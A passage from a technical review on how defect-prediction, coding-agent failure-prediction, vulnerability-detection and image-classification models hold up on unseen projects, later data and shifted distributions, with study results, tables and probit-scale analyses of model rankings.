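|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam15 | 0.492 | 0.487 | 0.641 | 0.637 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Ma12 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.581 | 0.577 | 2 | 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| Amasaki15 | 0.388 | 0.368 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 3 | 3, 2, 4, 3 |
| CamargoCruz09 | 0.389 | 0.345 | 0.468 | 0.553 | 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
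| Watanabe08 | 0.392 | 0.373 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 5 | 4, 4, 2, 2 |

Respecting time order lowered average F1 by 0.005 to 0.044 and hardly changed AUC for four of the five methods. The exception, CamargoCruz09, scored below chance in the ordinary test, which may indicate a fault in that run. Bangash and colleagues describe the differences as small to negligible, although many are statistically significant. These falls are far smaller than those in the malware study, perhaps partly because holding out whole projects had already removed near-copies of the test records from the training data.

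Performance differed widely between periods, which the averages do not show. Across cutoffs and window lengths, the standard deviation was 0.05 to 0.09 for F1 and 0.01 to 0.05 for AUC. In one configuration, Nam15's F1 fell from above 0.8 at one cutoff to about 0.35 at the next.

Changes in the share of defective classes alone can produce swings of this size. In log4j 1.2, released in May 2002, 92% of classes were defective, compared with 15% in the next release in the data, xalan 2.4 from August 2002. The rule that flags every class would have an F1 of 0.96 on the first and 0.26 on the second. This would also explain why AUC, which does not depend on the share of defective classes, was steadier.

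Bangash and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by balancing the classes, and the scores still varied. But balancing discarded many records, and the standard deviation of AUC rose to between 0.08 and 0.12. The smaller samples probably added noise, so the check does not rule out the explanation.

The results also do not isolate the effect of time, as the researchers acknowledge. Releases of the project xerces occur only in the first few periods and releases of camel only in the last few, so the projects in the data change along with the period. Splitting the history into two halves, each with fewer changes of project, did not reduce the variation, but each half also had less data.

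The rankings changed mainly among methods with similar scores. Watanabe08 was last in the ordinary test and second in two of the time-aware configurations, but its F1 stayed within about 0.03 of the other three lower-ranked methods. Nam15 had a clear lead and kept first place on average in all four configurations.

Changing the data affected the ranking of methods more than respecting time did. In Herbold and colleagues' original ranking, which used more collections of data, CamargoCruz09 and Watanabe08 ranked highest of these five methods and Nam15 ranked lowest. On the 14 dated projects, the order was almost reversed, even in the ordinary test.

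### Newer methods and the reliability of probabilities

Newer methods rank code better than older ones, but their F1 is not clearly higher. Avelino and colleagues used 82 datasets, 62 of which are releases of 31 projects, to test their method of choosing classifiers for each file. They left out one project at a time, with all its releases, but did not order the data by date, so the training data could include later releases of other projects.

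| Collection | F1 | AUC | Clean code wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEEEM | 0.385 | 0.755 | 3.5% |
| NASA | 0.140 | 0.737 | 1.9% |
| PROMISE | 0.316 | 0.709 | 9.7% |
| ReLink | 0.560 | 0.734 | 19.0% |

The new method had a significantly higher AUC than four older methods, including Turhan and colleagues' filter, CamargoCruz09 and Watanabe08, but its F1 did not differ significantly from any of theirs. On PROMISE, Watanabe08, published 18 years earlier, had the highest F1 of all the methods compared, at 0.368.

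The method's AUC was similar in all four collections, but its F1 was four times higher on ReLink than on NASA. Differences in how common defects were probably explain part of this gap. The method also flagged very little code on NASA, which suggests that its ordering of files carried over to new projects better than its threshold for flagging them. A team that reviews a fixed number of files, rather than every file the model flags, needs only the ordering.

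Teams that use the predicted probabilities themselves also need calibration. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Software Defect Prediction*, examined whether a model's confidence indicates how good its predictions are. From 40 candidate classifiers, they chose 16 that behaved differently from one another. They tested these within projects on 36 datasets and across projects on 32. The cross-project tests paired datasets from the same collection and used each to predict the other. When the paired datasets differ in age, one of the two tests trains on later data to predict earlier data (time travel).

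Confidence is the average distance of a dataset's predicted probabilities from 0.5. Within projects, higher confidence went with higher AUC and fewer false alarms, with rank correlations of about 0.44 and −0.48. Confidence had almost no relation to F1. Models that ranked well were not always well calibrated, since the correlation between AUC and expected calibration error was only −0.26.

Some of these relations changed direction across projects. On the PROMISE datasets, higher confidence went with lower calibration error within projects (a correlation of −0.21) but with higher calibration error across them (0.23). A team that took high confidence as a reason to trust the probabilities would therefore tend to be misled when it applied the model to another project. On AEEEM, the correlation between confidence and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome,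 where higher is worse) changed from −0.18 within projects to 0.33 across them.

Peng and colleagues count 15 reversals among 45 correlations on AEEEM, 5 on PROMISE and 2 on NASA. These counts overstate the evidence because the 45 correlations combine nine measures of quality with five measures of confidence, and for yes-or-no predictions the five are almost interchangeable. The 15 reversals on AEEEM may therefore amount to about three distinct findings, and the 5 on PROMISE to one. AEEEM also contains only five datasets, and the correlations are modest, so the study is better evidence that confidence needs checking on each new project than that it misleads in a predictable direction.

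### Predicting when coding agents fail

AI coding agents have created a related prediction problem. An agent is a language model that works on a software issue by reading files, editing code and running tests. Its runs can be long and expensive, so researchers try to predict from the early part of a run whether it will fail. The predictor has to work on projects whose code repositories were not in its training data.

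Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested this directly on 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of language model and agent software. They split the data into five folds, keeping all issues from a repository in the same fold. On their main dataset, a model given only simple features of the issue's description, such as its length, had an AUC of 0.57. Adding counts of the agent's actions in its first 20,000 tokens (units of text) raised this to 0.61.

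Most of that modest success came from recognising hard issues. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue, AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance. A small language model they trained to tell such attempts apart also scored 0.50. By contrast, predicting from the success rate of other attempts at the same issue gave an AUC of 0.97 across all issues, even though that rate contains no information about the individual attempt.

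Part of the signal also came from differences between repositories. When the researchers compared only runs on different issues within the same repository, AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.56. A random split could worsen this problem, because a predictor could memorise which repositories are hard. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) holds out one repository at a time in one of its tests because the web framework django alone supplies 46% of its cases.

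A less strict split gave similar AUCs on other data. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, kept each issue in one fold but allowed issues from the same repository in both training and test data. Their predictors had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.63, while a score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the issue reached 0.92. Because the two studies used different runs, the similar AUCs do not show that predictors work equally well on new repositories.

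Other researchers predict an issue's difficulty before any agent starts. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, predicted the share of agents that would fail each of 2,594 issues. They trained on three sets of issues and tested on a fourth. The rank correlation between predicted and actual failure rates ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 and was lowest on the set with more recent issues. Some repositories appear in more than one set, so this is only a partial test of transfer to new projects. The inputs also include the correct solution and its tests, which help benchmark designers but would not be available for an unsolved issue.

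The predictions did not help Srinivasan and colleagues save effort. They simulated a policy that stopped runs with below-median scores after 20,000 tokens and restarted them, within a total budget of 75,000 tokens. In all four combinations of model and agent software, this policy solved 5 to 8 percentage points fewer issues than letting every run continue.

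## Vulnerability detection on unseen projects and later code

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. Researchers usually train models for one of two vulnerability detection tasks. In function-level detection, the model predicts whether a single function is vulnerable. In security patch detection, it predicts whether a commit, which is a recorded code change, fixes a vulnerability. Many training examples for both tasks come from fixes for flaws listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Function datasets typically label the version of a function before the fix as vulnerable and the version after it as safe.

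### Why random splits give high scores

Random splits put closely related code in both the training and the test data. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. The repaired version of a function can be in the training set while its vulnerable version is in the test set. A single commit can also make similar repairs to several functions, which a random split then divides between the two sets. Functions from one project also share a coding style, and some projects have a much larger share of code labelled vulnerable than others. A model can therefore score better by recognising a project's style, even if it has learned nothing about security.

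Vulnerability detection models score much lower on projects they were not trained on. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues, 2026) lists results, most of them taken from a 2023 study, for 523,956 functions from several datasets. CodeT5 Small, a language model for code, had an F1 of 0.48 on a random split and 0.17 on 95 projects kept out of training. The F1 of the paper's own model fell from 0.40 to 0.18.

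Part of the fall in F1 is due to the lower share of vulnerable functions in the unseen projects. The error rates in the table imply that this share was under 4%, compared with about 8% in the random test set. At the lower share, CodeT5 Small's F1 would have dropped to about 0.33 even if the model had been just as good at recognising vulnerable functions. The rest of the fall came from the model performing worse, with its recall dropping from 61% to 17%.

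### Security patches from 20 datasets

The largest comparison of splits is by Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*. Detecting patches automatically would be useful because public advisories appear a median of 25 days after the patch, and many fixes never get one. Loose and colleagues combined 20 datasets with more than 180,000 commits and trained 270 models with 125 million to 80 billion parameters. They compared splits on 88,687 commits to C and C++ projects, 32% of them labelled as fixes. To keep projects separate, they put all commits from a project and its copies into the same part of the data.

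The table gives F1 scores for CodeBERT, a small language model for code.

| Input | Random split | Projects kept apart | Time split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message and code | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Message only | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Code only | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The model did almost as well with the commit message alone as with the whole commit. That result is partly circular, because some of the source datasets identified fixes by searching commit messages for keywords or CVE numbers. A model given the messages can learn to look for the same terms. Such a model would be much less useful for fixes that developers don't announce, because those messages usually lack the terms. Loose and colleagues therefore ran their remaining experiments on code alone.

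With only code as input, testing on projects absent from the training data lowered F1 by 16 to 28% for CodeBERT, for a larger language model, and for a simple word-frequency baseline. The resulting scores were poor. Because 32% of the commits are fixes, flagging every commit gives an F1 of 0.48, slightly below CodeBERT's 0.53 and slightly above the baseline's 0.47.

Loose and colleagues also measured how many fixes a model misses when it may flag at most 0.5% of the commits labelled harmless. A strict limit matters because fixes are rare in ordinary development. If 100 of 10,000 commits are fixes, a model that misses 80% of them at this limit produces 20 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

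Every model that Loose and colleagues fine-tuned on code alone missed at least 80% of fixes at this limit. CodeBERT missed 99% when tested on projects that were not in its training data. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, did best, missing 80 to 81% in its most favourable tests, which used only fixes with a CVE entry. Adding related statements from the same function did not help consistently. A system that also uses code from elsewhere in the repository had an F1 0.07 higher than a comparable model without that code, but it missed 91% of fixes, while the comparable model missed 93%.

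### How a change in project mix can look like drift

Splitting the data by time lowered CodeBERT's F1 on full commits from 0.88 to 0.58, a much larger drop than splitting it by project caused. A change in which projects supply the test data can produce such a drop even if security fixes have not changed over time.

Suppose a model finds 80% of the fixes in project A and 30% of those in project B, and neither rate changes as project B supplies a growing share of the data.

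| Year | Fixes in A | Fixes in B | Fixes found | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 750 | 75% |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 550 | 55% |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 400 | 40% |

Overall recall falls by 35 points even though the model performs as well as before on each project. Calculating recall separately for each project, or keeping the projects' weights fixed from year to year, would show that the model's performance had not changed. These checks work only for projects that appear throughout the history. If B first appeared in year 3, poor results on it could be due to the later date or to the project being new to the model.

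The combined data have this problem because their source datasets contain commits from different projects in different periods. Loose and colleagues put the commits in date order and moved a window of fixed size forward in small steps, training and testing a new CodeBERT model on code alone at each position. F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.29 as the window advanced. Meanwhile, the projects in the training and test data became less alike, more test commits came from unseen projects, and the share of fixes declined. Loose and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data affected the result more than genuine change over time did.

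The analysis shows that date and composition changed together, but not how much each contributed. Unfamiliar projects alone cannot explain the fall in the main comparison, because F1 on full commits was 0.76 when every test commit came from an unseen project, compared with 0.58 on the time split. A lower share of fixes can explain some of the remaining difference, since the time split, unlike the malware tests in *TESSERACT*, did not hold that share constant. But it cannot explain why CodeBERT missed 88% of fixes at the strict false positive limit on the time split and 69% with projects kept apart, because the miss rate at a fixed false positive rate does not depend on how common fixes are. The later period may contain unusually hard projects or worse labels, or the fixes may have changed. Separating these causes would require enough dated commits from the same projects throughout.

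### Separate tests for projects, dates and kinds of fix

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) designed test groups to separate some of these causes. They used 8,065 pairs, each a vulnerable C or C++ function and its repaired version. They held out whole projects first, then flaws disclosed in 2024 from the remaining data, then certain kinds of fix from what was left. They identified these kinds by grouping patches with similar changed lines. They also kept two test groups that resembled the training data. Each pair stayed together, so a model could not train on one version and be tested on the other.

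A fine-tuned CodeBERT model classified 57.4% of functions correctly among the later disclosures and 51.7% in the unseen projects, compared with 50% for guessing. It classified both functions correctly in 39.5% of familiar pairs, 22.5% of pairs with new kinds of fix, 19.8% of later pairs and 18.9% of pairs from unseen projects.

Ievtushenko and colleagues compare these figures with the 25% expected from independent guesses, and take the lower values as a sign of systematic error. But the two functions in a pair are nearly identical, so a model often gives them the same label and gets exactly one right. A better comparison is between pairs that the model labelled correctly and pairs that it labelled the wrong way round. The reported percentages imply these approximate counts:

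| Test group | Both right | Both wrong | Same label for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later disclosures | 24 | 6 | 91 |
| Unseen projects | 28 | 23 | 97 |

The model could still tell vulnerable from repaired code to some extent in the later disclosures, but its results in the unseen projects could have been due to chance. This suggests that an unfamiliar project is a bigger obstacle than a later date, though the evidence is weak. The difference in accuracy between the groups is 5.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 12. The time test also has only one cutoff, and the results come from a single training run.

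The model flagged 51% of repaired functions as vulnerable in unseen projects and about 40% in later disclosures, but it missed about 46% of vulnerable functions in both groups. These figures support the paper's claim that unseen projects cause false alarms, but not its claim that later disclosures cause missed flaws.

### Recent flaws in Linux and Chromium

In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) tested how older detectors handle newly disclosed flaws. They collected 200 vulnerabilities disclosed from May 2025 onwards, half in the Linux kernel and half in the web browser Chromium. The test set also included all the other functions they could extract from the affected files, so only about 2% of its 13,326 functions were vulnerable. They tested two detectors, each trained separately on four older datasets.

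F1 was between 0.03 and 0.09 for all eight combinations. A rule that flags every function would score 0.04. One combination flagged almost every function, so it found all the vulnerable ones but had a precision of only 2%. When a vulnerable function was paired with its repaired version, no combination classified both correctly in more than 5.4% of pairs.

LineVul, a detector that uses CodeBERT, had the most striking fall. After training on the BigVul dataset, it had an F1 of 0.91 on other BigVul functions but only 0.07 on the new flaws. The change in prevalence explains very little of this drop, because LineVul would still have had an F1 of about 0.88 on the new test set if its error rates had stayed the same.

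The later date is not needed to explain the fall either, because the same model also did poorly on other code from before 2025. Its F1 scores were 0, 0.02 and 0.13 on the three other older datasets, which differ from BigVul in their projects, labelling methods and share of vulnerable code. Its results on the new flaws also depended heavily on the project. It flagged at least one vulnerable function for 76% of the Chromium flaws but none of the Linux flaws, so a different mix of the two would have changed its overall recall considerably.

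Li and colleagues found a much smaller fall when they tested models on later code. They trained five small models on an older dataset and measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe functions left unflagged. Balanced accuracy fell from 74.4% on the newest functions of each vulnerability type in that dataset to 68.5% on functions from commits made between October 2023 and October 2024. Recall fell from 75% to 58%, while false alarms became slightly less common. The fall was probably smaller partly because the first test already respected time order and the two datasets had similar labelling rules. The projects still differed, so the 5.9-point fall does not measure the effect of time alone.

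Lu and Lagaisse also tested four openly available language models released before May 2025, without training them for the task. All had F1 scores below 0.09, and none got more than 6% of the pairs right. These results do not show whether performance declined, because there are no scores for the same models on older flaws. They are also a poor guide to current AI systems, because the models had 16 to 32 billion parameters, saw one function at a time and had little room to reason before answering.

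### Labels that change as people discover flaws

A vulnerability can remain unnoticed for years. The label "safe" often means only that nobody has reported a flaw yet, and it may change after a model has learned from it. For example:

1. In 2014, a function is in use and has no known flaws. A dataset compiled that year would list it as safe.
2. In 2016, someone discovers a vulnerability in it, and the developers publish a fix.
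3. In 2019, researchers compile a dataset that lists the 2014 version as vulnerable and the repaired version as safe.

To simulate a model built in 2014, the researchers must change the label of the 2014 version back to safe, as with the software company's late bug reports. They must also leave out the repaired version, which did not yet exist. Splitting the functions by code date does not solve the problem, because the labels still come from 2019.

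The same change affects test scores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, but people know about only 20 of them. A model flags 40 functions: 12 with known flaws, 18 with undiscovered flaws and 10 that are safe. Based on the flaws known at the time, its precision is 30%. Once people have discovered all the flaws, its precision is 75%. Recall is 60% in both cases, since the model flagged 12 of the 20 functions with known flaws and 30 of all 50 vulnerable functions.

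Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025), in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, rebuilt four datasets year by year using the dates the flaws became public. For each year, they trained five kinds of model on what was known by then. They tested each model on held-out records from the same period and on flaws published in the following year. Recall was significantly lower on the following year's flaws for three of the five kinds, while precision did not differ significantly for any.

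Paramitha and colleagues also expected later models to do better because they had more training data. Of 40 tests for a trend in precision or recall, only one showed a significant improvement, and they conclude that most of the models were not learning. But each trend covers only a few years, and some yearly test sets were tiny, including one with a single function, so even a steady improvement could easily fail to reach significance.

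The main experiment also left out the most important part of the problem, vulnerable functions that are labelled as safe because their flaws are not yet known. The datasets did not record when developers wrote the code, so Paramitha and colleagues used the date each flaw was published. A function therefore entered the data only when its flaw became known, and no model trained on a vulnerable function labelled as safe. In an additional experiment, they added functions whose flaws were not yet known to the test data and labelled them "safe". Recall hardly changed for most models, but precision fell, as in the example above, because the models flagged most of these functions.

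In a 2019 study that Paramitha and colleagues use for comparison, Jimenez and colleagues trained random forests on software releases using only the flaws reported by the time of each release. For Linux and the encryption library OpenSSL, precision and recall were both lower on average than with complete labels.

### Bad labels and missing context

Low scores on unseen projects might reflect faults in the test rather than a failure to generalise. Labels can be wrong, and the code shown to the model may not contain enough information to tell whether it is vulnerable.

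Loose and colleagues asked security experts to check a random sample of 200 commits from their main collection. The labels were correct for 92% of the commits labelled harmless and 91% of the fixes with a CVE entry. For fixes without a CVE entry, which make up a fifth of the collection, only 29% of the labels were correct if the flaw had to be plausibly exploitable, and 67% if a security-related change was enough. When the experts reviewed errors by Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same collection, they found that most of the supposed fixes it had missed were mislabelled.

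Wrong labels also make the strict miss rate hard to interpret. If 7.6% of the commits labelled harmless are really fixes, a perfect detector would flag them too and far exceed the 0.5% limit. To meet the limit, it would have to raise its threshold until it flagged only about one in 15 of these unlabelled fixes. If it scored labelled fixes the same way, it would miss about 93% of them. The 7.6% comes from a small sample, but even a true figure of 2.5% would make this perfect detector miss 80%. Loose and colleagues acknowledge that the measure understates what models can do. The finding that every model missed at least 80% is therefore weak evidence that the models are poor.

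Label errors and missing context do not easily explain the difference between splits, because they affect random splits too, and F1 was clearly higher there. They could cause the difference only if they helped models on projects seen in training, for example because the labels for one project tend to be wrong in the same way. A model could then learn these errors from the training data and score higher by repeating them in the test. It would lose that advantage on a new project, so keeping projects apart would still give the better forecast of the score there.

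Missing context can have a similar effect. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found that nine in ten papers from the previous five years defined vulnerability detection as a yes-or-no decision about a single function. Almost none of the functions they examined from the most popular datasets allowed this decision without further context. For example, a function that does not check its input may be safe only if every caller checks that input first. Many functions labelled vulnerable were vulnerable only because of how other code called them, and many labelled safe would have been vulnerable with different callers.

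If the function alone is not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable, a model can score well only by using features that happen to correlate with the label. According to Loose and colleagues' summary of this work, a classifier that only counts words had an F1 comparable to those of deep learning models on popular benchmarks. Risse and Böhme had also found earlier that leading models could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions.

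Missing context is therefore a likely reason why models fail on new projects, and this explanation is compatible with distribution shift. When the input is only a function's text, the same input can be safe in one project and vulnerable in another, so the relation between input and label differs between projects even though the security rules are the same. In Loose and colleagues' review of errors on CVE-based fixes, 54% of the misses had no decisive evidence in the changed lines. The experts spent most of their time looking for that evidence elsewhere.

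AI agents can search a repository for context in the same way, but old vulnerabilities test them poorly because the answers may be in the models' training data. When Loose and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 only the changed lines of a commit, without web access, it repeatedly gave the correct CVE number or commit identifier. A fair test needs fixes published after the model's training data ended. For GLM-4.7, a 355-billion-parameter model they tested without further training, their CVE-based collection contained only 18 such fixes.

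## Whether model rankings survive a change of data

Someone choosing between models needs to know which will do best on new data, even if nobody can forecast how well it will do. In defect prediction, the ranking of methods nearly reversed when researchers changed the collection of projects. Rankings have been much more stable in image recognition, where researchers have scored hundreds of models on familiar data and again on new data to see whether the first score predicts the second.

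### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took photographs that had been uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked out those that showed a given class, such as a breed of dog. The grids also contained original test images, so the researchers could choose new images that workers selected about as often as the original ones. After they removed wrongly labelled images by hand, 10,000 remained. They also made a set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

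Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Of the 65 ImageNet models, those originally in 21st, 30th, 64th and 65th place all kept their positions. The models that changed places had similar scores. PNASNet had been first with 82.9% and a version of NASNet fourth with 82.5%. Both got 72.2% of the new images right, which put NASNet first and PNASNet third.

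Chance cannot explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. Recht and colleagues also tested how much the choice of images matters by drawing three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the set that matched the original's selection frequencies, 3.2 points below on images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above on the images that workers selected most often. All the labels were correct, so the way images were selected changed accuracy by 14 points. But selection frequency does not explain the drop on the matched set, because it averaged 0.73 there and 0.71 in the original.

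The other possible cause is that researchers had overused the original test images by tuning models against them for almost ten years. Data from the competition website Kaggle let researchers measure this effect without distribution shift. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition but their private scores only at the end. Both parts come from the same distribution, so if private scores are clearly lower, contestants have adapted their models to the public part.

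In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of the 34 scored by accuracy, 33 had private scores close to the public ones, and the organisers of the remaining one confirmed a problem with how its data were split. Among the top 10% of submissions, two more competitions showed a substantial gap, one with brain recordings from only seven people and the other with a public test set of 90 cases. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the gap for the best entries was about one point at most. This is indirect evidence about ImageNet, which researchers reused for much longer, but it makes overuse an unlikely reason for a drop of 11 points or more.

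### Accuracy on the line

The ImageNet scores contain more direct evidence. The first section mentioned that newer models lost less, which counts against overuse. But losses in percentage points can mislead, because a model at 98% has few errors left to remove. The probit scale avoids this problem. It converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. These are the results for four ImageNet models, from the oldest to the newest:

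| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original, probit | New, probit | Loss, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.16 | −0.15 | 0.31 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

ResNet-152 and VGG-19 each lost more than 11 percentage points, but ResNet-152 stayed ahead and its lead grew from 4.1 points to 5.1. On the probit scale, the two models lost almost the same amount. The CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues list lost between 0.42 and 0.47 on that scale, with no trend from older to newer. Newer models therefore lost fewer percentage points largely because of the scale. There is still little sign that overuse of the test set grew over time, though Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude overuse that lowered every model's new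 score by a similar amount.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in other kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to large neural networks, and fitted a line to their in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the probit scale. The table gives the R² of each line.

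| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later replication of its test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | The new test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras at other sites, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
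| Wildlife photographs | Cameras at other sites, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite test resembles deployment most closely, because all its new images were taken at least two years after those in the training data. When Miller and colleagues changed the settings, the length of training or the amount of training data, models moved along the line but rarely off it.

If the slope a is positive, the models stay in the same order, and if it is between 0 and 1, they also move closer together on the probit scale. The offset b is the probit score on the new data of a model that got 50% of the old cases right. With a = 1 and b = −0.35, roughly the values for ImageNet, a model's accuracy falls from 50% to 36%, from 90% to 82%, or from 98% to 96%.

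A team cannot work out a and b from its old data. The three ImageNet test sets with different selection frequencies all gave good linear fits, but their average accuracies ranged from 12 points below the original to 2 points above it. The team can therefore use the linear relationship to choose among models, but not to predict how many errors they will make. For that, it needs to test at least a few models on labelled new data, fit the line to their results, and use it to predict the accuracy of other models. The adaptation bound, by contrast, limits the error of a single model but does not predict the order of several.

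Even a very good fit leaves the order of close competitors uncertain, and these are often the only models a buyer is considering. Suppose the accuracies of a group of models on the new data have a standard deviation of 10 points. With an R² of 0.996, individual models typically lie about 0.6 points from the line. If one model's predicted accuracy is half a point higher than another's, and their deviations from the line are independent, the predicted order will be wrong about 29% of the time. With an R² of 0.88, it will be wrong nearly as often even when the predicted lead is 3 points.

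The models also have to be of a similar kind. For the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues also applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training them on it, and their scores fell less on the new images than those of CIFAR-10-trained models with the same original score. Comparing models from different groups can therefore give the wrong ranking, even when the line fits well within each group.

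### Two explanations for the line

Recht and colleagues show how a change in difficulty could produce a line. Suppose a model has skill s and gets an image of difficulty t right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the model's accuracy is Φ((s − m)/√(v + 1)). Its probit score is then a linear function of its skill on any such test set, so its scores on two test sets are also linearly related:

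a = √(v₁ + 1)/√(v₂ + 1) and b = (m₁ − m₂)/√(v₂ + 1)

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, a is 1 and b is negative, which is close to what happened on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues present this explanation as an illustration, not the true cause. It assumes that the same images are hard for all models, which is much of what needs explaining.

Miller and colleagues derive a line without this assumption. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input consists of d measurements, scattered around the point yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the probit score θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). In the new data, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ becomes γσ. The new probit score is

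(α/γ) · θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖) + (β/(γσ)) · θ·Δ/‖θ‖

The first term is α/γ times the old score. The second term depends on how closely the weights align with a random direction. With d measurements, this alignment is typically about 1/√d, so the second term is negligible for images with thousands of pixels, leaving a line with slope α/γ.

The derivation requires the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned. It fails if an attacker chooses Δ to mislead particular models. It also fails if the measurements vary more in some directions than in others but the shift adds equal noise in all of them, because this hurts models that rely on faint patterns more than other models. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 and found that R² was only 0.44 with random noise of equal size in all directions, but rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images.

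### When better scores go with worse results

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study is Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images in which models have to detect tumour tissue. The images come from several hospitals, which stain and photograph samples differently. Among models with about 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at another hospital ranged from 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Accuracy at the training hospitals was therefore almost no help in choosing a model for a new hospital.

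Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the correlation on Camelyon17 could even be negative. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks many times each, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the old hospitals but lowered it at the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because they compared models in this way. They found other reversals, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets.

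The range of old scores within each network was narrow, though, and the trend became obvious only when Teney and colleagues added models trained to rely on different features. Their results show that the best model for new data can have a lower test score than other models, but not how often this happens among the models a buyer would normally compare.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one reason model rankings can change with the data, a combination of wrong labels and irrelevant inputs. A linear classifier may have a few inputs that determine the label and many nuisance inputs unrelated to it. If it is trained until it fits every record, including mislabelled ones, it has to use the nuisance inputs to memorise the errors. This may do little harm on familiar data, but if the nuisance inputs change in deployment, their many small effects can add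 up and lower accuracy.

Their theorem gives a lower limit on the damage. Let k be the number of nuisance inputs the model uses, with weights between τ and M in size. On average the shift pushes these inputs against the model's weights by at least γ, with random variation σ. Let C be the largest score by which the model classifies any case as positive. If C is less than kτγ, the shift turns a positive prediction negative with probability at least

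1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, this is 22% for 50 nuisance inputs and 99% for 100. More training data can make the problem worse, because at a fixed rate of labelling errors a larger dataset contains more errors to memorise. The model may then use more nuisance inputs even as its accuracy on familiar data improves.

Sanyal and colleagues produced the reversal in two experiments. In the first, a network judged whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and the digit's colour was associated with the label. Accuracy on old and new data rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. In the second, they linked the labels of satellite images to geographic regions, corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks on the images. Among networks that had memorised all the training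 labels, those that were more accurate on old images did worse on new ones. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and weaker but still positive when training stopped before the network had memorised everything. Few real datasets have so many wrong labels, though the uncatalogued security fixes in the previous section may be an exception.

### Tests that cannot expose a shortcut

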